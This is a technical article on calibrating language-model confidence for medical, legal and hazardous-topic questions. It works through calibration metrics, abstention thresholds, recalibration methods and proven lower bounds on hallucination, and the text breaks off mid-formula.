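# Calibrating language models to reduce confident errors on medical, legal and dangerous-topic questions

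## Confidence, accuracy and the cost of a wrong answer

Large language models answer questions about drug doses, court deadlines and hazardous chemicals in the same fluent prose whether they are right or wrong. A model is well calibrated when its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. A hospital or law firm using such a model can check the doubtful answers, add a caution to them or withhold them. The practical question is whether better calibration reduces the harmful errors that reach people, and how many useful answers people lose as a result.

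ECRI, an American non-profit that works on patient safety, ranked the misuse of chatbots first among health technology hazards for 2026. One of its examples concerns electrosurgery, in which a surgeon cuts or seals tissue with an electric current that leaves the body through a return electrode, a pad on the patient's skin. *Misuse of AI chatbots tops annual list of health technology hazards* reports that ECRI asked a chatbot whether the pad could go over the patient's shoulder blade, and the chatbot wrongly answered that the placement was appropriate. Following this advice would have put a patient at risk of burns.

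A general disclaimer under every reply that chatbots make mistakes would have helped little, because it would also have appeared under the correct replies. The chatbot needed to warn the team that it was unsure about this particular pad placement and that they should check the pad's instructions before the operation. It would also have had to leave such warnings off most of its sound advice, or the team would soon have stopped reading them.

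The bad advice was a hallucination, which OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* defines as a plausible but false statement from a language model. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) also includes confidence in the definition. It helps to separate confidence from falsehood, because calibration can remove the confidence without correcting the false statement. A confident error is a wrong answer given with high stated or implied confidence and no warning.

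### Where a confidence figure comes from

A language model computes a probability for each token, a word or piece of a word, that it writes. Multiplying these gives the probability of the whole answer. The product is tiny for long answers, so researchers usually take the geometric mean instead. Four tokens at 0.9 each multiply to 0.66, but their geometric mean is 0.9. Either figure applies only to one particular wording. If a model splits its probability between "paracetamol" and "acetaminophen", two names for the same drug, each name gets a middling probability even though their combined probability is close to 1.

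Verbalized confidence is the confidence a model states when prompted, such as "I am 80% sure". Hedging with words like "possibly", declining to answer or asking for details can also indicate uncertainty. Developers can also ask the same question several times and count how often the answers agree, which takes several times as much computation. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, point out that chatbot users see only the model's text. They rely on the stated confidence and the hedging, whatever the token probabilities are.

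A model's answer often contains little warning that it may be wrong. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026), a study of how models communicate risk, reviews earlier work in which models hedged sparingly and an experiment in which they reported 94% confidence on average, whether their explanations were good or bad. Hedging may still be informative when models are prompted to hedge. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (Tao, Dong and colleagues, 2025) compared token probabilities, stated confidence numbers and hedging in 80 models on MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice exam, and hedging performed best by roughly 10%. However, a second model judged how uncertain each answer sounded, and Tao and colleagues had checked that judge only on a small scale. The judge also tended to mark answers as uncertain when small models had simply failed to follow the instructions.

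Studies disagree partly because they measure confidence differently. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) tested five open models on four question sets. They held each answer fixed and changed only the text before it when measuring its token probability. The average token probability was 0.15 after a bare question and 0.73 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer, which moved the same answers from mostly underconfident to overconfident. In 8 of the 20 combinations of model and question set, the change also reversed whether token probability or the model's stated confidence looked better calibrated. A claim that one signal is better calibrated than another therefore means little unless the prompt is also reported.

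### Three measures and what each leaves out

Two hypothetical models each answer 1,000 questions and get 900 right. Model A assigns 90% confidence to every answer. Model B assigns 98% to 800 answers, of which 784 are right, and 58% to the other 200, of which 116 are right. Both are perfectly calibrated, since 784 is 98% of 800 and 116 is 58% of 200.

The most common measure of calibration is expected calibration error, or ECE. It sorts the answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps in proportion to the number of answers:

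ECE = Σ (n_m / N) × |acc_m − conf_m|

Here n_m is the number of answers in bin m, N is the total number of answers, acc_m is the share of answers in the bin that are right, and conf_m is their average confidence. A and B both have an ECE of zero, which is a perfect score. Anyone who knows a model's overall accuracy can bring its ECE close to zero by using that accuracy as the confidence for every answer, which is all A does.

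ECE is also hard to estimate. A sample of 25 answers with a true accuracy of 80% will typically score about six points above or below that by chance, and because the formula takes absolute values, these chance errors add up instead of cancelling. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) showed that binned ECE can be large even for a perfectly calibrated model. The result also depends on the number and width of the bins, and *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) quotes a review warning that this freedom lets an analyst "fudge results (whether purposefully or unintentionally)".

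For medical use, averaging over all patients is probably the larger worry. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) describes a predictor that is calibrated over the general population but miscalibrated for patients with a certain medical history. Because there are few such patients, their errors barely change the overall score. A model can therefore have a low ECE on a mixed set of medical questions and still be dangerously overconfident about one rare condition.

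The Brier score, which comes from weather forecasting, is the mean squared distance between confidence and outcome:

Brier = (1/N) × Σ (p_i − y_i)²

The Brier score is the average of (p_i − y_i)² over all answers, where p_i is the model's confidence in answer i, and y_i is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A lower score is better. Suppose the true chance of being right is p and the model reports q. The expected penalty is p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², which rearranges to (q − p)² + p(1 − p). The second term doesn't depend on q, and the first is smallest when q equals p, so the model minimizes its expected penalty by reporting the true chance of being right. Statisticians call a measure with this property a proper scoring rule, and *Classifier Calibration* (2021) traces the observation that nobody can game the score back to Brier.

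Averaged over all answers, the same two terms become a calibration part and a refinement part. *Posterior calibration and exploratory analysis for natural language processing models* (2015) applies this split to language software. The refinement part shrinks as a model sorts its answers into groups that are nearly all right or nearly all wrong. The calibration part is zero for both A and B, but the refinement part is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.090 for A and about 0.064 for B, so B has the lower, and so better, Brier score. The Brier score's weaknesses are that it combines two different faults in one number and that its penalty has a ceiling. A wrong answer receives a penalty of 0.81 at 90% confidence and 0.98 at 99%, a small increase given that people are far less likely to check the second answer.

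AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures discrimination, which is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Model A gives every answer the same confidence, so its AUROC is 0.5, the same as chance. Model B's is 0.86. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, so a model could squeeze them all into the range from 95% to 99% and keep the same AUROC while being very overconfident.

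A model can do well on calibration and badly on discrimination, or the reverse. For hedging language, Tao and colleagues found almost no correlation between ECE and AUROC across their 80 models. Medical statistics has the same distinction, but calibration is reported less often. *Goodness-of-Fit Tests and Calibration Machine-Learning Algorithms for Logistic Regression with Sparse Data* (2026) cites a review in which discrimination was reported for 63% of prediction models and calibration for only 36%. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration results in the public reports for nine language model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, though they call this an illustration and not a full survey.

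### Missing knowledge and incomplete questions

A model may have low confidence because it never learned the fact, such as how two rarely combined drugs interact. This is called epistemic uncertainty. It may also have low confidence because the question has no single answer as asked. The answer to "How much paracetamol can my child have?" depends on the child's weight, and the answer to "How long do I have to sue?" depends on the place and the kind of claim. Uncertainty that comes from the question or the world is called aleatoric uncertainty.

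ECE, the Brier score and AUROC treat missing knowledge and ambiguity alike, yet the two call for different responses. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense recommend looking the fact up or training the model further when knowledge is missing, and declining to answer when the question is ambiguous. Declining seems too blunt when a question is incomplete. If a question about a dose left out the child's weight, a pharmacist would ask for it and then answer.

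Kalai and colleagues give an example with both kinds of doubt. They asked three chatbots what "PGGB" stands for. ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude an investment fund and DeepSeek "Perfect Guard Group Buy", all of which were wrong. An abbreviation without context can stand for many things, and the chatbots evidently lacked the right expansion too. Any of them could have responded with a question about where the user had seen the abbreviation. A low confidence figure would have been correct, but the user could not have learned from it whether to supply more context or look elsewhere.

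### When an answer is worth the risk

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0 and an error costs L points. If the probability of being right is p, answering earns on average

p × 1 − (1 − p) × L

This is better than abstaining when it exceeds zero, that is, when p(1 + L) is greater than L. So the system should answer when

p > t, where t = L / (1 + L)

The threshold t is 0.5 at L = 1, 0.8 at L = 4 and 0.99 at L = 99. Ordinary exam-style accuracy scoring sets L to zero, so a guess is always worth making.

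Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) applied this principle to pattern recognition, setting out the best rule for a system that may reject an input instead of classifying it. In the notation of *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020), the penalty is 1 for an error and c for a rejection, and the system should answer when its probability of being right exceeds 1 − c. With c = 0.2 the threshold is 0.8, the same as with L = 4, where abstaining scores 1 point less than a correct answer and an error scores 5 points less. According to the same paper, the exact probability is often unimportant. At a threshold of 0.8, the decision is the same whether the true figure is 0.88 or 0.96, and an error in the confidence matters only when it moves an answer across the threshold.

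However, a working system can't observe p, so it has to use the model's own confidence instead. This is why calibration matters. If the model's confidence is 90% on answers that are right 60% of the time, they all pass a threshold of 0.8.

The algebra also doesn't determine what L should be. A made-up expansion of an acronym is a nuisance, as Kalai and colleagues observe, while a made-up load limit for an elevator is a hazard. In law, one invented citation, like those a New York lawyer took from ChatGPT and filed in court, can undo the benefit of many sound ones. Abstaining may also do harm when a person has no doctor to ask. If the penalty for abstaining is a, the threshold falls to (L − a) / (1 + L), which is 0.6 for L = 4 and a = 1. Two hospitals with the same model could reasonably choose different thresholds.

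### Two calibrated models, two results

Coverage and selective risk describe how a system with a threshold performs. Coverage is the share of questions it answers, and selective risk is the error rate among those it answers. *Selective Time Series Forecasting via Metalearning* (2026) writes coverage as P[s(X) = 1] and selective risk as E[loss | s(X) = 1], where s(X) is 1 if the system accepts question X and 0 if it abstains.

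Set L = 4, so that t = 0.8. Model A has 90% confidence in everything and therefore answers everything. It makes 100 errors and scores 900 − 400 = 500. Model B answers the 800 questions on which it has 98% confidence and abstains on the 200 at 58%. It makes 16 errors and scores 784 − 64 = 720. Coverage is 100% for A and 80% for B, and selective risk is 10% for A and 2% for B. The price is that B withholds 116 correct answers in order to withhold 84 wrong ones. At four points an error that is a good bargain. With a lower penalty it might not be, as the calculation for other thresholds makes plain:

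| Threshold t | Penalty L | A: errors | A: correct answers withheld | A: score | B: errors | B: correct answers withheld | B: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1 | 100 | 0 | 800 | 100 | 0 | 800 |
| 0.80 | 4 | 100 | 0 | 500 | 16 | 116 | 720 |
| 0.95 | 19 | 0 | 900 | 0 | 16 | 116 | 480 |

At t = 0.5 both models answer every question, so B's better sorting has no benefit. At t = 0.95 model A answers nothing, and 900 correct answers are lost. Calibration alone is therefore not enough. Model A is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence gives no information about which answers are wrong, so any threshold that removes its errors also removes all its correct answers.

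An operator may prefer to set a target error rate instead of a penalty for each error. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) distinguishes such approaches from Chow's cost-based one. If a hospital will accept at most 2% errors among the answers its staff see, B can meet the target at 80% coverage, but A cannot meet it at all because any selection from A's answers is random and will still be about 10% wrong.

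Good sorting is not enough either. Model C gives the same answers as B but with inflated confidence, 99% for the 800 and 85% for the 200. It ranks the answers in the same order, so it has the same AUROC as B. But at t = 0.8 it answers all 1,000 questions, makes 100 errors and scores 500, exactly as A does. C's Brier score is still better than A's (0.079 against 0.090), so the Brier score does not reliably show how a model will perform at a given threshold. An operator can easily fix C by comparing its confidence with a few hundred marked answers, seeing that 85% is too high, and correcting it with temperature scaling or a similar adjustment. This kind of adjustment cannot fix A, because changing 90% to another single figure would still give every answer the same confidence.

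Models with similar average scores can also differ in how many very confident errors they make. In *BAS*, Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) propose a score that applies the answer-or-abstain rule at every threshold from 0 to 1 and averages the result. A model with confidence s answers at all thresholds up to s. A right answer then scores s, and a wrong one scores s + ln(1 − s), which is −1.4 at 90% confidence, −3.6 at 99%, and falls without limit as confidence approaches 100%. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, Llama 3.3 and Mistral's medium-sized model had nearly the same ECE (68.1% and 68.8%) and nearly the same area under the curve of selective risk against coverage (0.75 and 0.74), but they scored −2.97 and −1.26 on the new measure. More of Llama 3.3's wrong answers had confidence close to 100%. The score gives all thresholds equal weight, but Wu and colleagues allow other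 weightings, and a clinic that works only at t = 0.95 should weight the score toward that threshold.

Real systems usually have some of A's fault and some of C's, and C's is much easier to fix. *One Model, Two Precisions* (2026) describes a model of 0.6 billion parameters that got 49.6% of its test questions right and was overconfident, with an ECE of 0.181. Simple recalibration cut the ECE to between 0.014 and 0.032, which is close to perfect. Sorting right answers from wrong ones was harder. When the model answered only the half of the questions on which it looked most reliable, its accuracy rose to between 62% and 66%, depending on the signal, and to 67% with three signals combined, so about a third of the answers it gave were still wrong. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) explains that how close a system comes to ideal abstention depends on how well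 it can predict its own mistakes, and rescaling its confidence adds no information about where those mistakes are.

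## Ways to correct a model's probabilities and priors

A hospital that licenses a language model usually can't retrain it, but it can correct the confidence attached to each answer by adjusting the model's output without changing its weights. Most of these corrections require a calibration set, a few hundred questions with known answers that weren't used to train the model.

### Temperature scaling

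When a model chooses among fixed options, it computes a raw score, or logit, for each one. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. Temperature scaling divides every logit by the same number, T, before that conversion:

p_k = exp(z_k / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Here z_k is the logit of option k and p_k is its new probability. With two options, only the gap between the logits matters. At T = 1, a gap of 3 gives the preferred option a probability of 1 / (1 + e⁻³), or 95%. Setting T = 2 halves the gap and lowers the probability to 82%, while T = 0.5 doubles the gap and raises it to 99.8%. Dividing by a positive number can't change which logit is largest, so the preferred option and the model's accuracy stay the same.

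Some companies show their customers probabilities but not logits. Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, prove that temperature scaling can be done with the probabilities alone. The operator raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. With T = 2, for example, probabilities of 95.3% and 4.7% become about 82% and 18%.

The operator chooses the T with the lowest average log loss on the calibration set. The log loss for one question is −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave the correct option. Suppose the model answers 100 two-option questions, always with a logit gap of 3, and gets 82 right. At T = 1, each of the 18 errors has a loss of 3.05, and the average loss over all 100 questions is 0.59. At T = 2, the loss per error falls to 1.70 and the average to 0.47. The best value is 1.98, which makes the model's confidence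 match its 82% accuracy.

The search takes a fraction of a second and has a single solution, provided the calibration set contains at least one error. If it contains none, lowering T always improves the fit, so the search pushes every confidence toward 100%. Mattei and Loureiro point out that this can happen just because the set is too small. A model that is right 98% of the time has a 36% chance of answering 50 questions without a mistake, so calibrating on a short medical quiz could easily make an overconfident model worse. One remedy they give is to forbid values of T below 1.

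Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, tested temperature scaling on image and document classifiers. On a collection of small photographs in 100 categories, it cut one network's ECE from 16.5% to 1.3%. Matrix scaling, which fits thousands of numbers instead of one, overfitted the calibration set and raised the ECE to 25.5%. For a classifier of news articles, temperature scaling only cut ECE from 8.0% to 4.1%. Results from these networks are a poor guide to how well temperature scaling works on current language models, but fitting too many numbers to too few questions is still a danger. Guo and colleagues also assumed that the calibration questions came from the same distribution as later questions, which a hospital can't take for granted.

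Chatbot developers also use "temperature" for a setting that controls how varied the text is. The formula is the same, but developers usually pick this sampling temperature by hand, and the software applies it at every token as the model writes. A temperature near zero makes a chatbot give almost the same answer every time, even if the answer is wrong. Raising the temperature doesn't reliably make the output more uncertain. Mattei and Loureiro built a toy model of two-token texts in which a higher temperature sometimes made the whole text more predictable, because the first token affected how predictable the second one was.

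### Platt scaling and isotonic regression

In a two-option question, temperature scaling can only move confidence toward or away from 50%. If a model is right 40% of the time when it reports 60% confidence, no value of T will fix it. Platt scaling adds a shift:

q = σ(a·z + b), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here z is the logit of the original confidence, ln(p / (1 − p)), and q is the corrected confidence. The operator finds a and b by logistic regression on answers marked correct or incorrect. For example, with a = 0.5 and b = −0.5, 99% becomes 86%, 90% becomes 65% and 60% becomes 43%.

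Isotonic regression fits a step function that never falls as confidence increases, without assuming a particular curve. Suppose that answers at 70% confidence are right 60% of the time, those at 80% are right 55% of the time, and those at 90% are right 75% of the time. Because accuracy falls between the first two groups, the method merges them and, if they are the same size, assigns 57.5% to both. This flexibility helps when the miscalibration is irregular, but with few marked answers the steps reflect chance. On the photographs with 100 categories, isotonic regression left Guo and colleagues' network with an ECE of 5.0%, compared with 1.3% for temperature scaling.

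Both methods accept any numerical score, including a percentage that the model writes in its answer, so they work on chatbots that don't provide token probabilities. In *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA*, Byun, Corbeil and colleagues (2026) used Platt scaling to cut the ECE of stated confidence on open questions about medical images from 0.419 to 0.042. AUROC didn't change, because Platt scaling with a positive slope *a* keeps the answers in the same order of confidence.

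Fitting a separate correction for each domain can change how a model's answers rank by confidence. Suppose a model gives 90% confidence to all its answers on 500 anatomy questions and 500 drug-interaction questions, but gets 475 of the anatomy questions and 350 of the drug-interaction questions right. A single correction fitted to all 1,000 answers lowers every confidence to 82.5%. A system that answers only when confidence is at least 80% would then answer every question and make 175 errors, 150 of them about drug interactions. Separate corrections assign 95% to anatomy and 70% to drug interactions, so the system answers only the anatomy questions and makes 25 errors, but it also withholds 350 correct answers about drug interactions. AUROC over the whole set rises from 0.5 to 0.72, even though all answers within a domain still have the same confidence.

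Correcting each domain separately requires more marked questions. With 100 marked questions in a domain and a true accuracy of 80%, the measured accuracy will often be off by four points and sometimes by eight. Reaching even that precision in each of ten domains would take 1,000 marked questions. An operator could begin with the domains where errors do the most harm and use a pooled correction for the rest.

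### Correcting for how common an outcome is

A model may have learned to recognize a disease from a collection of cases in which half the patients had it, while a clinic using the model sees the disease in only 2% of its patients. Prior correction multiplies the probability of each outcome by its new prior divided by its old one, and then normalizes:

p′_k = p_k × (new_k / old_k) / Σ_j p_j × (new_j / old_j)

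If the model gives a patient a 90% chance of having the disease, the calculation for the clinic is:

- disease: 0.90 × 0.02 / 0.50 = 0.036
- no disease: 0.10 × 0.98 / 0.50 = 0.196
- corrected probability of disease: 0.036 / (0.036 + 0.196) = 15.5%

The formula follows from Bayes' theorem. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Prior-Shift Adaptation* (Sipka, Sulc and Matas, 2021) explains that the model's probability combines the old prior with the evidence from the case. Dividing by the old prior leaves the evidence, which is then multiplied by the new prior. Unlike temperature scaling, this correction can change which answer is most likely. In this example, the answer changes from "disease" to "no disease", and it would have stayed "disease" only if the original probability had been above 98%.

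A 15.5% chance of disease may still call for action. *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues, 2023) recommends choosing the decision with the lowest expected cost. If a false alarm has a cost of 1 and a missed disease has a cost of 10, sending the patient home has an expected cost of 0.155 × 10 = 1.55, compared with 0.845 × 1 = 0.845 for further tests. The comparison is meaningful because it uses the corrected probability.

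Godau and colleagues tested the approach on 30 medical image tasks, changing the ratio of cases from balanced to as much as ten to one. Temperature scaling alone left the networks miscalibrated. Adding a shift for each outcome and weighting the fit by the new prevalences kept calibration error near zero and reduced the expected cost of decisions by 25% on average. The gains held when the prevalence estimates were slightly wrong. Of 53 earlier papers that used the same image collections, only one explicitly mentioned recalibration.

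Adjusting the prior assumes that cases of each outcome look the same in both populations. Sipka and colleagues give the example of an outbreak, where a disease becomes more common but its symptoms don't change. The assumption is less likely to hold when a model moves from a hospital to a family doctor's practice, where patients come earlier and with milder symptoms. Pneumonia cases then look different, and adjusting the prior can't correct for that. The same problem arises in law, because disputes that reach a published judgment differ from those that settle.

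A language model's old prior is unknown, which is a further problem. The prevalence it learned from textbooks, case reports and web pages may differ from one disease to the next, and may also depend on the prompt. If the prompt gives the 2% prevalence and the model has already taken it into account, applying the formula would correct for it a second time, lowering 15.5% to 0.4%.

An operator with labeled local cases doesn't need to guess the old prior. *A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift* (2026) adds the same constant to the logit of every patient's probability and picks the constant so that the average probability matches the prevalence in a pilot group. This is Platt scaling with the slope *a* fixed at 1. The correction requires known outcomes, and some clinical outcomes take two years to arrive.

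Saerens and colleagues published a method in 2002 for estimating the new prior from unlabeled cases when only the old prior is known. The method corrects each case's probability using the current estimate of the new prior, averages the corrected probabilities to get the next estimate, and repeats until the estimate settles. Suppose a model with an old prior of 50% gives 18 of 100 patients a 90% chance of disease and the other 82 a 10% chance. The average, 24%, is the first estimate. Correcting each patient's probability with that estimate gives a new average of 16%, then 13%, and the estimate eventually settles at 10%.

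This method only works if the classifier is fully calibrated and reasonably accurate, as *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) notes. Temperature scaling may not be enough. *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (2019) found that it can leave the average predicted probability of an outcome different from its real frequency. An older alternative infers the priors from the classifier's predictions and known error rates, but it can give impossible values on small samples. Sipka and colleagues describe a classifier that is right 80% of the time for either outcome. If it assigns a whole sample to one outcome, the equations put that outcome's prior at 133% and the other's at −33%.

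### Removing a preference for certain labels

Language models also tend to assign more probability to certain answer labels, such as "Yes" or "B", whatever the question. *Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace et al., 2021) gave GPT-3 one positive and one negative film review as examples, then "N/A" in place of a third review. An unbiased model would have split its probability evenly between the two labels, but GPT-3 gave "Positive" 61.8%.

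Zhao and colleagues' remedy, contextual calibration, divides each label's probability by the probability the model gives that label when the input is "N/A", then rescales the results to sum to 1. Suppose the model gives "Positive" 61.8% and "Negative" 38.2% for "N/A", and 60% and 40% for a real review. The ratios are 0.60 / 0.618 = 0.97 and 0.40 / 0.382 = 1.05, so "Negative" becomes the more likely label, at 52%. Zhao and colleagues compare this to zeroing a weighing scale and distinguish it from calibration in the statistical sense. The arithmetic is the same as in prior correction, with the model's response to "N/A" as the old prior and an even split as the new one. An even split is a questionable target when the real outcomes are unbalanced, as with a rare drug reaction.

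"N/A" isn't always neutral either. In tasks that ask whether one sentence answers or follows from another, *Batch Calibration* (2023) found that a model may treat two "N/A" entries as a match, so the correction adds bias. *Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning* (2023) uses random words from the task's own texts instead. Labels of several tokens also need a length adjustment, which *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) makes before dividing.

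In newer models, the effect of label corrections depends heavily on the task. *RBCorr* (Bhatt and Ivanova, 2026) tested such corrections on 12 open-weight models. With the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, contextual calibration raised accuracy by about 7 to 12 points on four sets of yes/no questions but lowered it by about 10 to 14 points on MMLU, a four-choice exam. The instruction-tuned version lost at most 1.7 points on MMLU. The paper's own method averages each label's log-probability over about 100 labeled questions, split equally among the correct labels, and subtracts that average. It raised the base model's accuracy from 59% to 88% on a reading test and changed its MMLU results by at most a point.

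They also applied corrections fitted in one setting to another, counting a transfer as successful if it kept at least 80% of the gains. Only 22% of transfers between datasets succeeded, and only 10% of those between models or between prompts. The experiment concerned label preferences, not confidence in general, but it suggests that an operator should refit a correction for each domain and whenever the model or the prompt changes.

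### Confidence for free-text answers

Most chatbot users don't give the model a list of options, so software has to get a confidence figure some other way. P(True) does this by turning the problem into a two-option question. The model writes an answer, the software asks the model whether that answer is true or false, and the probability of "True" becomes the confidence. If "True" gets 0.56 and "False" gets 0.14, P(True) is 0.56 / (0.56 + 0.14) = 80%. The operator can then recalibrate this number like any other confidence figure. Because the same model writes and judges the answer, it has the same gaps in knowledge at both steps, and a model that learned a wrong dose may well confirm it.

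One way to estimate a model's confidence is to sample several answers to the same question and calculate the share that match. This requires only the model's text output. Byun and colleagues used 20 samples, so 14 matching answers would give a confidence of 70%. Exact matching doesn't work for sentences, however, because "10 mg daily" and "take one 10 mg tablet each day" give the same advice in different words.

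Semantic entropy, which *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023) introduced, measures how far the sampled answers differ in meaning. A second model checks each pair for entailment, meaning that one answer follows from the other. *Improving Uncertainty Estimation through Semantically Diverse Language Generation* (2024) gives the rule for grouping: two answers belong together if each entails the other. The software then adds up the probability in each group and calculates

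H = −Σ_c p_c ln(p_c)

where p_c is the share of group c. Suppose ten answers about a drug dose contain six that mean 10 mg, three that mean 20 mg and one that means 5 mg. The entropy is 0.90. If all ten meant 10 mg it would be 0. Without grouping, ten different wordings of the same dose would score 2.30, which would look like extreme doubt.

The resulting score is not a probability, so the operator needs answers marked right or wrong to convert it into the probability of being right. The grouping can also fail, since an entailment model that overlooked the difference between milligrams and micrograms would group a safe dose with a dangerous one. *Semantic Uncertainty* acknowledges that the method still gives too much weight to words that don't matter.

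Consistent errors are a larger problem for both agreement and semantic entropy. If a model has firmly learned the wrong dose, all its samples will agree and the entropy will be zero. *Improving Uncertainty Estimation through Semantically Diverse Language Generation* explains this by splitting total uncertainty into the spread of answers under a given model, which is all that semantic entropy measures, and the uncertainty about the model itself.

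Semantic entropy can still be a large improvement on token probabilities. *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared signals across three models and three sets of factual questions, with thresholds set so that the system answered the same share of questions with each signal. Of the answers the system withheld, 59% were wrong when it used token probabilities and 85% were wrong when it used semantic entropy, so it withheld fewer correct answers with semantic entropy. Semantic entropy did about as well on this measure as a model trained to abstain. The paper also found that training a model for accuracy often weakened its own confidence signals, which is another reason to refit after every update.

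### What each method requires

The methods an operator can use often depend on their access to the model. Sampling works with any chatbot, while temperature scaling requires probabilities that some companies don't provide.

| Method | Output required | Labeled data | Can it change the preferred answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | Logits or probabilities of the options | Yes | No |
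| Platt scaling or isotonic regression on answer confidence | Any confidence score, including a stated one | Yes | No |
| Prior correction | Probability of each outcome | Not if both priors are known | Yes |
| Contextual calibration | Probability of each label | No | Yes |
| P(True) | Probability of "True" and "False" | Only to recalibrate | No |
| Agreement among samples | Text of several answers | Only to recalibrate | No |
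| Semantic entropy | Text of several answers and an entailment model | Only to recalibrate | No |

### From a score to an action

An operator could combine these methods in a system that treats a drug dose more strictly than a trivia question. A domain detector would classify the question, the model would draft an answer, and the software would adjust the model's confidence using the correction for that domain. The system would then compare the adjusted confidence with a threshold based on the harm an error would do. If the threshold is t = L / (1 + L), where L is the penalty for an error, a penalty of 1 for general facts gives a threshold of 0.5, and a penalty of 19 for drug doses gives 0.95. Conformal methods can also set a threshold, with a guarantee about the error rate under certain conditions.

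A model might report 92% confidence on three different questions. For a question about a capital city, the correction might lower this to 88%, and the system would answer. For a question about a drug dose, the correction might lower it to 70%, and the system would retrieve the official drug label and redraft the answer. If the new score were 97%, the system would give the answer with its source; otherwise, it would refer the user to a pharmacist. The third question might be about an appeal deadline but not name the court, so the system should ask which court.

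Hedging is a middle option between answering plainly and withholding the answer. Suppose a plain answer about a court deadline scores 1 if correct and −9 if wrong, and no answer scores 0. With a warning, a wrong answer might score only −1, because most readers would check it, and a correct one might score 0.5, because checking takes time. If p is the probability that the answer is correct, a hedged answer is better than none when 0.5p exceeds 1 − p, or when p is above 67%. A plain answer is better than a hedged one only when p is above 94%. Without the option of hedging, the threshold for a plain answer would be 90%, so adding that option raises the threshold. These numbers depend on readers heeding the warning.

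The detector can also make mistakes. If it misses 5% of drug questions, the system will apply the trivia threshold to 50 in every 1,000. A cautious system could average the penalties, weighted by the probability of each domain, instead of choosing one domain. If the detector gives a 20% probability that a question is about drugs, the expected penalty is 0.2 × 19 + 0.8 × 1 = 4.6, and the threshold rises from 0.5 to 0.82. This would work only if the detector's own probabilities were calibrated. A separate harm classifier would still have to screen for requests that the system shouldn't answer at any level of confidence.

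Retrieval also complicates the correction, because an answer drafted from a drug label has a different error rate from one drafted from memory. The operator therefore needs a second set of marked answers, produced with retrieval switched on. The thresholds are easier to change. Zhang and colleagues note that an operator can move the threshold at any time if the decision to abstain is made outside the model, whereas a model trained to abstain has a more or less fixed rate of answering. A hospital whose pharmacists are overwhelmed with referrals could lower the threshold the same day and use its marked answers to estimate how many more errors to expect.

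## What can be proved about calibrated models

Even after recalibrating a model and choosing a threshold, an operator can't be sure how many errors will reach users, but some limits can be proved. A model that only imitates its training text will write at least a certain share of falsehoods, however accurate that text is. If a system may decline to answer, its error rate can be proved to stay below a limit, as long as future questions resemble the ones in its calibration set.

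### Why imitating true text produces falsehoods

Developers first train a language model to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. This stage, called pretraining, produces a base model, which post-training turns into an assistant. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2024) asked how often a base model would state falsehoods even if every document in its training data were true.

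One of Kalai and Vempala's examples is a sentence about what a named woman ate for lunch last Tuesday. They call such facts arbitrary because no rule determines them. People post many sentences about such facts, so a good predictor of text has to treat these sentences as likely. But a model that composes a new one will almost always write something false. A model can learn the rules of arithmetic, so their theory gives no reason to expect errors there.

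The minimum rate comes from an estimate that Alan Turing devised and I. J. Good published in 1953. It uses the share of mentions that concern people who appear only once in a collection of text to estimate how often further mentions from the same source would concern people missing from the collection. If 200 of 1,000 mentions of birthdays concern a person who appears only once, the estimate is about 20%. A model that reproduces the frequencies of its training text will also write about people missing from the collection about 20% of the time. It has no information about their birthdays, so nearly all of those dates will be wrong.

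Kalai and Vempala prove that a calibrated model's hallucination rate is close to or above this share. By "calibrated" they mean, roughly, that pieces of information turn up in the model's output as often as in real text. They chose this definition over one based on token probabilities because old models that predicted each word from the previous two had well-calibrated token probabilities but wrote mostly gibberish.

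The bound varies with the kind of fact. If half of all posts about lunch describe something that appears nowhere else, a calibrated model should invent about half of its lunch posts. Titles of research articles appear on many web pages, so the bound for them is low. Models are still known for inventing references, so those errors must have another cause, such as limited capacity to store so many titles. By the same reasoning, calibration should not force a model to invent the standard dose of a common drug, but it may force a model to invent a drug interaction if the real ones are each described in a single case report.

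### Writing is harder than judging

Kalai and colleagues proved a more general result in their 2026 article. Let V be the set of plausible texts that are valid and E the set of plausible texts that contain an error. Now imagine a quiz in which half the items are valid texts, drawn as often as they occur in the training source, and half are random errors. The theorem uses the language model itself to take the quiz. It accepts a text as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. Then

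err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V| / |E| − δ

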